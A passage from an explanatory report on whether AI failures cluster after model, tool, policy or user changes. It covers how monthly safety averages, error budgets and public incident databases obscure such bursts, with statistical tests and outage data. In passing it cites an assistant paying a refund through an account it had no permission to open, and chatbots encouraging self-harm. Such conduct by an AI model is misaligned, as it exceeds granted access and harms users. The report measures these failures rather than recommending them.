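# Do AI failures cluster around changes, and do safety metrics hide it?

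## Failures, changes and the averages used to report safety

AI systems in daily use change often. An operator may replace the underlying model, connect the system to different software, rewrite its rules, or open it to new users. Engineers who run ordinary software have learned to look at changes first when something breaks. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping online services running, ranks change as the number one source of outages. AI failures may cluster around changes in the same way. This is hard to check, partly because organisations tend to report safety as one average for a whole month or quarter.

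Two imaginary customer-service assistants each handle 20,000 conversations a day, or 600,000 over a 30-day month, and each breaks its operator's rules 60 times that month. Assistant A has two violations every day. Assistant B has none until its operator switches to a new model. It then has 20 a day for three days, until someone finds the fault, and none for the rest of the month. Both operators accurately report one violation per 10,000 conversations for the month.

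Yet a customer who wrote to assistant B during the three bad days faced a risk of one in 1,000, ten times the published figure. The two operators also need different fixes. A's operator has a standing weakness that returning to an earlier model probably won't cure, while B's needs a safer way to release models. The monthly figure can't show which operator has which problem, because the total is the same whatever order the days come in. Google's *Embracing Risk* asks owners of ordinary services a similar question, whether a constant low rate of failures is worse than an occasional full outage. Both may produce the same number of errors but do very different damage to the business.

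Two questions come out of the example. One is empirical: do the failures of real AI systems concentrate around changes, as B's do? The other is about measurement: if they did, would the usual metrics show it? It is easy to slide from one to the other, and a yes to either leaves the other open. Failures might concentrate heavily around changes at a company that plots them every day against its release calendar, and there the cluster would be in plain view. In the other direction, the fact that a quarterly average *would* hide a cluster is only arithmetic. It gives no reason to think there is a cluster to hide. (A's monthly figure is just as uninformative about timing as B's, and A has no cluster.)

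### Failures, incidents and exposure

Here, a failure is an event in which a deployed AI system does something its stated requirements forbid, or does not do something they demand. Because failure depends on the stated requirements, the same output can pass in one conversation and fail in another. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instruct their graders that displaying data is not a violation if the user asked for it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want the definition to cover unacceptable processes such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, so an assistant that pays the correct refund through an account it had no permission to open has still failed. In their view, an assistant succeeds if it recognises that it lacks the information to decide and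 passes the case to a human.

An incident is a failure, or a group of failures with one cause, that someone noticed and recorded. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for operating AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as producing text), also includes detection in its definition. A count of incidents therefore depends partly on how hard people look for failures. B's 60 violations count as one incident once someone traces them to the new model. A's violations might count as 60 incidents, or as none if nobody notices two violations among 20,000 replies. A reader with only the incident counts could conclude that A was sixty times worse than B, or that A had no failures.

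Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, and the failure rate is failures divided by exposure. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. In their own data, comparing counts without exposure would be misleading. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Waymo's rate per thousand miles was about a seventh of Zoox's (0.083 compared with 0.593).

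Most published safety figures for AI agents are rates of this simple kind. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how such systems work and how to evaluate them, gives the standard form, which is the total number of violations over N tasks divided by N. Rabanser and colleagues also separate severity from frequency, so that a large number of clean tasks doesn't dilute the severity of one deleted database. They compute the share of tasks with no violation and the expected severity of the tasks that had one, then multiply the chance of a violation by that severity to get the risk. But neither formula includes dates, so shuffling the tasks would not change the result. Either one, computed over a whole reporting period, is a time-averaged metric.

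### Four kinds of transition

A transition is a dated change in the system or in its use. Four kinds matter here.

- **Model swap.** A bank replaces the model behind its assistant with a newer version, which answers tax questions that the old one declined.
- **Tool or API change.** (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) An airline's booking system begins to expect the month before the day, and a travel agent built on AI books 3 April when the customer wanted 4 March.
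- **Policy update.** A shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and its assistant goes on promising 30.
- **New user population.** A hospital opens to patients an assistant that it built for nurses, and patients read dose ranges meant for professionals as instructions.

Unlike the other changes, the policy update can produce failures without any change in what the system does. The shop's assistant gives the same reply on Monday and Tuesday, but only Tuesday's is a failure. The arrival of new users can be hard to date. The hospital has a launch day, but a product that spreads by word of mouth may have no such date for an analyst to record.

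There are decent reasons to expect failures after a change. Pan and colleagues list new users, new policies and altered APIs among the typical causes of AI failure. They also argue that evidence about a system's reliability is no longer valid once its model or tools change, because the tests were run on a different configuration. This is an engineering argument, and it doesn't measure how often failures follow changes. The same paper also treats retraining and policy revision as repairs, which is often why operators make them, so a change can lower the failure rate as well as raise it.

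### What chance alone would produce

Before anyone calls B's record a cluster, they need to know what a month without clustering looks like. It does not look like A.

The usual yardstick is the Poisson baseline, the pattern that appears when failures occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If the average number per period is λ, the chance of exactly k failures in a period is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

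where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Put in two failures a day. The formula gives a 13.5% chance of a day with none, 27% for exactly one, 27% for exactly two, and about 5% for five or more. So a month of pure chance should contain about four clean days and one or two days with at least five violations. Exactly two on each of 30 days in a row has a probability of around one in 10^17. A real record as tidy as A's ought to make an analyst suspicious, perhaps of a reviewer who files two reports a day and then stops. B's record fails in the opposite direction: at an average of two a day, the chance of 20 or more on a given day is below one in a trillion.

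Independent failures often occur close together by chance, because a failure at noon doesn't make another at 12:05 any less likely. In the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, when failure counts follow a Poisson distribution, the gaps between failures follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are more common than long ones. If failures average two a day, the average gap is 12 hours, but 63% of gaps are shorter than that, 8% are under an hour and 13.5% are longer than a day. On a chart, this looks like bursts of failures separated by quiet periods.

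People misread such charts. The best-known case comes from wartime London, where many people said that flying bombs fell in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, tested the idea by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting how many of the 537 bombs fell in each.

| Bombs in a square | Squares observed | Squares expected by chance (rounded) |
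|---|---|---|
| none | 229 | 226.7 |
| one | 211 | 211.4 |
| two | 93 | 98.5 |
| three | 35 | 30.6 |
| four | 7 | 7.1 |
| five or more | 1 | 1.6 |

Clustering would have left more squares with no hits or several hits than expected by chance, and fewer in between. Instead, the counts fit the Poisson distribution so closely that chance alone would produce a worse fit 88% of the time. The probability theorist William Feller used the same figures in his textbook and concluded, in *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, that randomness looks to the untrained eye like regularity or a tendency to cluster.

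Clarke's test worked because he picked an area over which the underlying density of hits hardly varied. For an AI system, λ should rise and fall with exposure, since a day with twice the traffic should bring twice the failures even if nothing is wrong. The failures must also be independent, and this condition is easier to break. Feller notes that wrong-number telephone connections fit the Poisson formula well unless the calls depend on one another, as on shared lines. One bad prompt template that spoils every conversation it touches would break the fit in the same way. After allowing for mileage and a time trend, Pan and colleagues found that monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as the Poisson model predicts for Waymo and three times as much for Pony AI, but barely more than it predicts for Cruise and Zoox. Clustering around changes could cause the excess, but so could a different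 mix of routes or cars.

A monthly total can also completely hide a burst of failures. Border (2021) proves in the lecture notes *The Law of Small Numbers* that the sum of independent Poisson counts is a Poisson count whose mean is the sum of their means. Suppose violations arrive at random for both assistants, but A averages two a day for 30 days, while B averages 20 a day for three days and has none for the other 27. Both monthly totals then follow the same Poisson distribution, with a mean of 60, so even decades of monthly totals couldn't distinguish the two assistants. NIST recommends approximating a changing failure rate by constant weekly or monthly averages, which is sensible when the rate changes slowly, but a monthly average is too coarse to show a three-day burst.

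### Service level objectives and budgets of violations

Some organisations now propose to manage AI violations with a budget, an idea from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services. Engineers choose an indicator, usually good events divided by all events, and set a target for it, called the service level objective (SLO), over a given period. The error budget is the gap between that target and 100%. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% SLO and 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

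Engineers make the same calculation with time. Google's *Availability Table* lists 43.2 minutes as the outage allowed in 30 days at 99.9% availability, which is a thousandth of the 43,200 minutes in that period. A service can meet this target whether it is down for all 43.2 minutes at once or for about 86 seconds every day.

A budget like this is mainly a way to settle disagreements between developers, who want to release quickly, and the people who keep the service running, who want them to slow down. Google allows new releases as long as some of the quarter's budget remains. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a service has overspent its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except top-priority fixes and security fixes. The target has to be below 100%, because otherwise the team could never safely update the service.

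The step to AI is short. A violation budget is the total number of violations that an operator permits over a period. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, calculate it for AI agents as

B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

and charge policy breaches, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, hallucinated actions and cost overruns to it along with ordinary failures. They then tie the agent's freedom to the balance. While plenty of budget remains the operator lets the agent do more unsupervised, and as the budget runs down more of its decisions go to human reviewers. If the operators of A and B each set an objective of 99.99% and count every conversation as one decision, each has a budget of 60 violations for the month. Both assistants spend exactly that.

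Whether to budget for safety violations at all is debatable. Microsoft sets default targets of 99.5% for task success, 99.9% for choosing the right tool and 100% for compliance with policy. The 100% target is understandable, but it leaves a budget of zero. Because the specification counts a budget as exhausted once consumption equals or exceeds the total, this budget is exhausted before any violation occurs. An operator who followed the rule literally would face a permanent alarm and would probably learn to ignore it.

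A positive budget has the opposite weakness, because it counts minor and serious failures as equal. Google compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers should fix the missing pictures promptly, but for the leak it would be appropriate to take the whole service down. An operator can reasonably allow 60 clumsy replies a month, but it would be strange to allow 60 leaks. A single budget that counts both would allow all 60 failures to be leaks.

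## Recording failures, changes and exposure

To test whether failures follow changes, an analyst needs to know when each failure happened, when each change took effect, and how much people were using the system at the time. In many companies, the support team has the complaints, the engineers have the release dates, and someone else has the traffic figures. The first step is to turn these into three records with consistent timestamps.

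| Record | One row for each | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Failure log | failure | times of onset, detection and report; severity; requirement broken; versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in force; user group; how someone found it; incident it belongs to |
| Change log | change | start and finish; kind of change; versions before and after; share of traffic on each version at each step; user groups affected; reason for the change; any reversal |
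| Exposure series | hour or day, for each version and user group | conversations, tool calls or task-hours; how many of them someone checked for failures |

Sharing a clock means using one time zone throughout. Suppose engineers in San Francisco change a tool at 6 p.m. on 9 April, and a customer in London gets a wrong answer at half past midnight on 10 April. If both logs use local time, the failure seems to follow the change, even though it came 90 minutes earlier.

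Each failure needs its own version entry because two versions often run side by side. Many operators send a new model a small share of traffic before widening its use. Suppose assistant B's operator had given the new model 5% of the 20,000 daily conversations, and that model had caused about one violation a day. One violation in 20,000 conversations looks unremarkable. But if the exposure series were also split by version, after a week the analyst could compare seven violations in 7,000 conversations on the new model with none in 133,000 on the old one, a difference that would be very hard to attribute to chance.

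Two of the less obvious fields, the reason for a change and the number of conversations checked, help prevent false conclusions. Some changes are repairs, which means the failures caused the change. Reviewers also check more conversations after a release. If they read 200 a day in a normal week and 1,000 a day in the week after a release, they will find about five times as many violations even if the failure rate stays the same.

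For agents, Pan and colleagues want a longer log, which would link each task to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the changes to its memory, the permission checks, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. Memory changes belong in the log because an agent that stores what it learns can behave differently without a new release. If the log records the version, memory and policy settings for each failure, an engineer can compare failure rates before and after a repair, and use much the same calculation for any other change.

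### Onset, detection, report and publication

A failure has up to four dates. Onset is when it happened, and detection is when a person or a monitor noticed it. The report date is when someone entered it in a log or sent it to a regulator, and the publication date is when outsiders could read about it. Only onset is useful for deciding whether a failure followed a change, but the later dates are usually easier to find.

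Suppose assistant B's operator switches models on 10 April, and the 60 violations happen on 10, 11 and 12 April. An analyst has decided in advance to look for extra failures in the seven days from each change (the risk window) by dividing the failure rate inside the window by the rate outside it (the rate ratio). B's reviewers file only 12 of the violations by 16 April and the other 48 between 17 and 20 April.

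| Date used | Violations, 10–16 April | Violations, other 23 days | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 60 | 0 | infinite |
| Report | 12 | 48 | 0.82 |

Traffic is the same every day, so comparing violations per day is enough. By report date, there were 1.7 a day inside the window and 2.1 a day outside it, which makes the new model look slightly safer than normal. If the operator also updated a policy on 17 April, the 48 late reports would fall in the policy update's window, and the model's failures would be wrongly attributed to that update.

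Delays longer than a week are common enough to matter. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by how long they stay hidden. Immediate failures trigger an alert within minutes, delayed ones are discovered within hours or days, and silent ones are discovered weeks or months later, through an audit or a complaint. Of 36 real incidents that Bajaj collected from court documents, regulatory filings and other public records, 53% were silent. That figure excludes another 14 cases in the dataset, which are synthetic composites. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. Still, a failure discovered after several weeks will fall outside a seven-day window if the log dates it by its discovery.

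Some failures have no clear onset. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say precisely when the faulty components entered the process, so both the failure and the change behind it lack a date. For cases like this, a log can record the earliest and latest possible onset, and the analyst can run the test with each. Leaving the onset blank is better than using the report date without saying so.

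### Changes that the deployer never sees

Many companies build their assistants on a model that another company runs. The provider can change that model without telling them, and the change is then missing from their logs.

Bajaj treats the silent update by an upstream provider as a type of failure in its own right. In March 2023, in Bajaj's example, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. They raised the matter on forums about 168 hours after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired. (168 hours is exactly one week, which is suspiciously round for a change that nobody announced.)

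A failure that follows a silent change appears to have no change behind it, so the analyst counts it outside the risk windows. This raises the background rate and lowers the rate ratio. A deployer whose failures all came from its provider's silent updates could examine its own records carefully and conclude that the failures were unrelated to changes.

Deployers can partly remedy this. If the provider returns a version identifier with each reply, the deployer can store it. The deployer can also send the same set of prompts every day and compare the answers with a baseline. Bajaj recommends monitoring the length of outputs and their similarity in meaning to earlier ones, because ordinary error monitoring won't detect a shift in content when replies arrive normally. If the answers matched the baseline on 4 May and differ on 5 May, the deployer records in the change log that a change occurred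 between the two tests.

These checks have to run in weeks without failures as well as weeks with them. If engineers search for silent changes only after a run of failures, they will find only the changes that preceded one. Harmless changes will stay out of the log, so changes will look more dangerous than they are.

### What the public sources record

An outsider has no access to these logs and has to make do with public records.

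| Source | Date on the record | Version | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | event, if known; otherwise a later date | product or model name, if known | no |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | news event | no | no |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | as in the AI Incident Database | as in the AI Incident Database | no |
| Agent Incident Registry | disclosure, with varying precision | vendor and target system | no |
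| Providers' status pages | provider's notices | name of the service | uptime, but not use |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | crash | yes, but companies can keep it confidential | no |
| California disengagement reports | disengagement | no | miles driven |
| US medical-device reports | event and report | device model | no |

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone may submit a news article or other document, and human editors decide which documents describe the same incident. It had 6,173 of these documents by May 2026, according to a workshop presentation (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). It is the most useful of the general databases for dates. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to enter the date of the event, or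 of the first harm in a long episode. If neither is known, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, or, as a last resort, the publication date of their main source. All of these dates go into the same field, so a record dated June may describe a failure in June or a lawsuit filed that month over a failure two years earlier. An analyst should therefore read the editors' notes before relying on the dates.

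The guide also excludes routine downtime and model errors that had no consequences. A bad release that gives thousands of people poor answers may not appear in the database unless someone documents a harm. The database also relies heavily on a few volunteers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions, and that most of the contributors they corresponded with submitted whatever they happened to read about.

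The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then pick out the incidents and the hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). The system runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. An article that appears later is likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit can enter the monitor as a new incident long after the failure. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and got 77 full matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. It has been re-annotating older records, but a jump in the series at that date could still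 come from the change.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. The severity labels are useful, but the tracker can't add version or exposure data missing from the original records.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised catalogue of 487 records about AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Most of them (285) describe a vulnerability reported to a vendor or an attack demonstrated in research, rather than a failure in ordinary use, and only five of those involved actual harm. Of the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analyse most closely, 75 came from one security research site. If that site published ten findings in a week, the registry would show a cluster, even if the flaws had existed for months. The registry can also hide a real cluster, because a campaign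 gets one record however many victims it has. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts track who publishes and do not estimate how often agents fail.

Status pages, where providers announce outages, are closer to an operations log. *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024) is a dataset covering eight services, drawn from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. These pages record many of the interruptions that the AI Incident Database leaves out. But a notice appears only after the provider has noticed a problem and decided to announce it, so its first timestamp is closer to when the problem was detected than to when it began. Status pages may also list a model as fully available when it replies promptly but gives wrong answers.

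Mandatory reports depend less on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues class vehicle crash filings as direct measurement, the strongest of their four grades of evidence. The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, including the software version, but the reports omit the miles driven by vehicles that didn't crash. California's disengagement reports include mileage, so Pan and colleagues could calculate rates from them. Both kinds of report have biases. Companies learn of more crashes, and so report more, when their cars transmit data automatically, and disengagements depend partly on how cautious the test driver is.

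Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US regulator, the FDA. The form records the dates of the event and the report separately, but the reports don't show how many patients used the device safely. Manufacturers can also report only the failures they learn of. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

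Newer AI laws won't soon provide pooled, public records of failures. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the state doesn't require public disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving certain general-purpose models, but doesn't require anyone to pool or publish the reports.

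*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases that draw on news also miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that incident records favour acute and alarming events, while slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. A sudden fault after a release is therefore more likely to be recorded than a steady trickle of failures like assistant A's, so public records may make AI failures look more concentrated than they are.

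### Why incident counts are not rates

The best-known incident counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. Williams and Scurrell cite its counts as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 2.4-fold rise in two years does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

The figures can't show that, because they don't account for how much AI was used. If use of AI doubled over those two years, incidents per use rose by about a fifth, but if use tripled, they fell by about a fifth. Both estimates assume that journalists and editors caught the same share of incidents each year. The count also depends on the database. When Mengesha and colleagues compared databases, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218.

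Mengesha and colleagues also show how the number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. These failures rose from an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots. They are also annual, and the authors acknowledge that their method would miss a spike that reversed within the year.

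Comparing AI incidents with the amount of AI news doesn't measure failures per use. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that incidents are rising in number but stable relative to all the AI-related events that the monitor detects in the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks each theme's share of coverage.

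Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify failures but decline to calculate failure rates from them. They reason that narratives can show how systems failed, which is enough to support a taxonomy of causes, but leave out the occasions when the systems worked, which a rate would need. Pan and colleagues ask for reporting standards that pair each narrative with exposure data, and for registries that publish how many systems are in use and how much work they do.

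This may be too strict for the question of clustering, because comparing the weeks after a release with other weeks doesn't require the true number of failures or users. If traffic and reporting habits stay constant, these unknowns cancel out, and the ratio of raw counts equals the ratio of failure rates. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures as long as the biases are stable.

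Unfortunately, a major release is when the biases are least likely to be stable. New users arrive, and journalists and researchers go looking for faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention to AI increases the number of reported incidents, and that coverage may fade as systems become routine. For a fixed amount of use,

observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (share of failures reported inside the window ÷ share reported outside it)

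If the press reports one failure in 100 during the week after a launch and one in 300 at other times, the reported failure rate will be three times as high that week even if the true rate is constant. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes calculating limits for the true effect that widen with the fraction of incidents that go unreported. Nobody knows that fraction for AI failures, and if it is large, the limits will be too wide to show whether failures increase after launches.

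No study seems to have compared the dates of incidents in these databases with release dates. None of the database analyses above does so, and Pan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that incident registries still lacked consistent reporting, exposure over time and field data tied to controlled changes. Someone could try it with the AI Incident Database by keeping only the records with a real event date and a named model, then comparing them with the providers' announcements. Many of the relevant changes would still be missing. When a company's chatbot misleads a customer, the relevant change may be the company's edit to its prompt or its switch to a newer model, and outsiders rarely know when that happened.

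Developers and deployers are in a much better position because they can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* calls partnerships with deployers the most direct way to obtain denominators. But access is difficult because, as Pan and colleagues note, detailed field data are often proprietary.

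## Testing whether failures cluster in time

An analyst with the three records can first test whether the failures cluster at all, without using the change log. These tests don't show why failures cluster. The easiest takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, and the hardest needs statistical software and at least several dozen failures.

### Failures per day

The dispersion index is the variance of the counts per period divided by their mean:

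D = s² / m

Under the Poisson baseline, the variance equals the mean, so D should be close to 1. Assistant A has the same number of failures every day, so its D is 0. Assistant B, with its three bad days, has a mean of 2, a variance of 37.2 and a D of 18.6 for the month.

D varies a little by chance. With n periods that follow the baseline, (n − 1) × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose limits are available in any statistics package. For 30 days, D lies between 0.55 and 1.58 in about 95% of such records. The approximation is poor when most periods have no failures. In that case, a computer can randomly assign the same number of failures to days 10,000 times and count how often D is at least as high as the real figure. If traffic varies, each day's chance of receiving a failure should be proportional to its traffic.

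D depends heavily on the length of the counting period. If B's violations fall at random within the three bad days, D is about 19 for daily counts but only 1.75 for hourly ones. Monthly counts would not show the clustering at all. It is safest to choose the period before looking at the data, and to make it about as long as the bursts that would cause concern.

### Gaps between failures

A log with exact times allows tests on the gaps. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean:

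c = σ / μ

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so c is 1 under the baseline. Clustering raises c above 1. Some researchers convert c into a burstiness parameter, (c − 1) / (c + 1). According to *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016), this parameter approaches 1 for extremely bursty records. It is 0 under the baseline and −1 for a perfectly regular record.

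Another test needs only two figures, the median gap and the mean gap. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that a gap is longer than t is e^(−λt). The median is the value of t that makes this chance one half, which is ln 2 / λ. The mean is 1/λ, so

median gap / mean gap = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

When failures cluster, a few very long gaps raise the mean gap without moving the median much, so the ratio of median to mean falls. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (Lu, 2013) studied supercomputer outages in the early 2000s. On one machine, the gaps had a mean of 8.1 days, a standard deviation of 14.5 days and a median of 1.7 days. So c, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 1.8, and the ratio was 0.21.

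Gap tests can miss a burst completely. Every gap in assistant B's month lies inside the three bad days, because the quiet periods before the first violation and after the last are not gaps between violations. If the violations fall at random within those days, c is about 1 and the ratio is about 0.69, the same as if they had fallen at random across the whole month. When a second burst a month later adds a 27-day gap, c rises to about 9.

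Lu's data include a similar real case. In a cluster of 520 computers called Platinum, the gaps between outages of individual computers fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if outages were random. Yet 501 of those computers went down on a single day, when the daily average was 30. (Lu puts the probability of that at 6 × 10^−14, which is much too high. The Poisson formula gives about 10^−410.) The clustering appeared only in the daily count for all the computers.

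The order of the gaps can also matter. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) describes a memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each gap and the next. It is positive when short gaps tend to follow short gaps. Two records can contain the same gaps, and so have the same c and median, even if only one has its short gaps next to each other.

### Incidents at eight language-model services

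In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) analysed the status-page notices they had collected in *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports*. For each of the eight services, they measured the time from the start of one incident's investigation to the start of the next. They published the mean and median gaps but not the ratios. The last two columns below are new calculations from their figures.

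| Service | Incidents | Mean gap (days) | Median gap (days) | Ratio | Lower limit under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 242 | 5.64 | 1.99 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT | 157 | 4.01 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DALL·E | 34 | 18.24 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Playground | 36 | 39.93 | 16.80 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Anthropic API | 80 | 5.22 | 2.09 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Claude | 90 | 4.79 | 1.74 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
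| Anthropic Console | 72 | 5.73 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Character.AI | 41 | 8.74 | 3.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

To allow for chance, the lower limit is set 1.96 standard errors below 0.69. With n gaps, the ratio's standard error under the baseline is about 0.72/√n. All eight services fall below the limit, Playground and Character.AI only just, so incidents at these services did not arrive independently at a constant rate.

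The eight results are not independent, because one fault can hit several services. Chu and colleagues report that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services. Their chart shows 168 such incidents, but they collected only 141 reports from Anthropic, so the chart apparently counts each incident once for every service it hit. Counting each incident only once gives 56 out of 104, or 54%. Even so, the three Anthropic rows largely describe the same events.

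To see how long a busy spell lasts, an analyst can use the autocorrelation of the counts, which compares each period with the one k periods later:

r(k) = Σ (y_t − m)(y_{t+k} − m) / Σ (y_t − m)²

where y_t is the count in period t. If the counts are independent, r(k) should stay within about ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.36 for 30 days. For assistant B it is 0.63 at one day, 0.25 at two days and −0.12 at three. The correlation disappears about as quickly as the burst does.

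The language-model services show a much longer pattern. Chu and colleagues found significant positive correlations between incidents up to 12 weeks apart for OpenAI and up to seven weeks apart for Anthropic, which had a shorter history. With monthly counts, the correlations lasted three months for OpenAI and one month for Anthropic. The daily correlations also rose and fell in a seven-day cycle. Both providers had clearly more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all the services peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

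Isolated bursts of a few days wouldn't produce a correlation lasting 12 weeks, but steady growth would. ChatGPT's website visits and incidents both rose steeply over the same period. The low ratios are therefore evidence against a constant rate, but only weak evidence of short bursts like B's.

These figures are now out of date. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry covering 30 providers, lists 727 incidents for Anthropic alone between January 2025 and October 2026, more than one a day. Readers can run the remaining tests on the raw and cleaned files that Chu and colleagues published. For later records, they can use *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), an open tool that collects reports from status pages and calculates autocorrelations and the gaps between failures. By January 2025 it had collected 414 reports from OpenAI and 225 from Anthropic.

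### Other causes of the same pattern

Growth in use alone can lower the ratio substantially. Suppose a service averages one incident a week for a year and four a week the next year, with incidents occurring at random within each year. Over the two years, the median gap is 1.5 days and the mean is 2.8, a ratio of 0.54, which is close to ChatGPT's 0.51. To correct for this, researchers can measure the gap between failures by use instead of time, for example by counting conversations. If failures rise in proportion to use, the ratio returns to 0.69. An outsider would need a substitute for usage data, such as website visits.

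Counting the conversations between failures, instead of the time, also removes a weekday pattern if the pattern comes from usage. If it comes instead from staff making changes or noticing faults mainly during working hours, the analyst can compare Mondays with Mondays, or let the expected count differ by day of the week. A weekday pattern has a fairly small effect on D when failures are rare. For a system that averages two failures a day, with three times as many on a weekday as on a weekend day, D rises only to about 1.28.

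A trend in the failure rate can also look like a cluster, because a system that improves steadily will have most of its failures early in the record. Allowing for a straight-line trend corrects for this, but a very flexible trend can also remove evidence of real clusters. If the analyst fits a separate rate for every week, the week of B's bad release gets a high rate, and most of the evidence of the burst disappears.

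Combining the gaps from unlike services into one list can make random failures look clustered. If one service has a mean gap of 4 days and another has a mean gap of 40, and both fail at random, the combined list has a ratio of 0.43. Calculating the ratio for each service separately, as in the table above, avoids this problem. Putting all the incidents on one timeline is also safe if the services fail independently, because the combined record is then still Poisson. It isn't safe for Anthropic's services, because one fault would often appear as three incidents at the same moment.

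Duplicate reports distort this test the most. Wu collected 8,189 raw reports from status pages and other sources, and merging those that described the same event left 5,868 incidents. Anthropic's 1,529 reports became 727 incidents, and OpenAI's 1,299 became 650. During a single outage in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 tickets for its Kimi service, one an hour. Adding the 34 one-hour gaps between those tickets to a random record of 36 incidents with a mean gap of ten days would lower the ratio of the median gap to the mean gap from about 0.69 to about 0.06.

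The analyst should merge reports of one fault, but only when they share a cause or at least an affected component, because merging everything that happens close together would also delete real clusters. The analyst also has to choose between testing failures, which shows whether the harm is concentrated, and testing incidents, which shows whether separate faults tend to arrive together. B's 60 violations are heavily clustered when counted as failures, but they are a single incident, and one incident can't form a cluster.

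### Regression on exposure

A regression can make several of these corrections at once. It predicts the count for each period from the exposure and anything else that the analyst wants to allow for. In its simplest form,

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + α + βt

where α sets the overall failure rate and β is its trend over time t. The exposure term is the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, because twice the use should produce twice the failures. Terms for days of the week or for software versions can go on the end.

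The analyst then compares the actual counts, y, with the predicted counts, μ:

φ = Σ [(y − μ)² / μ] / (number of periods − number of estimated coefficients)

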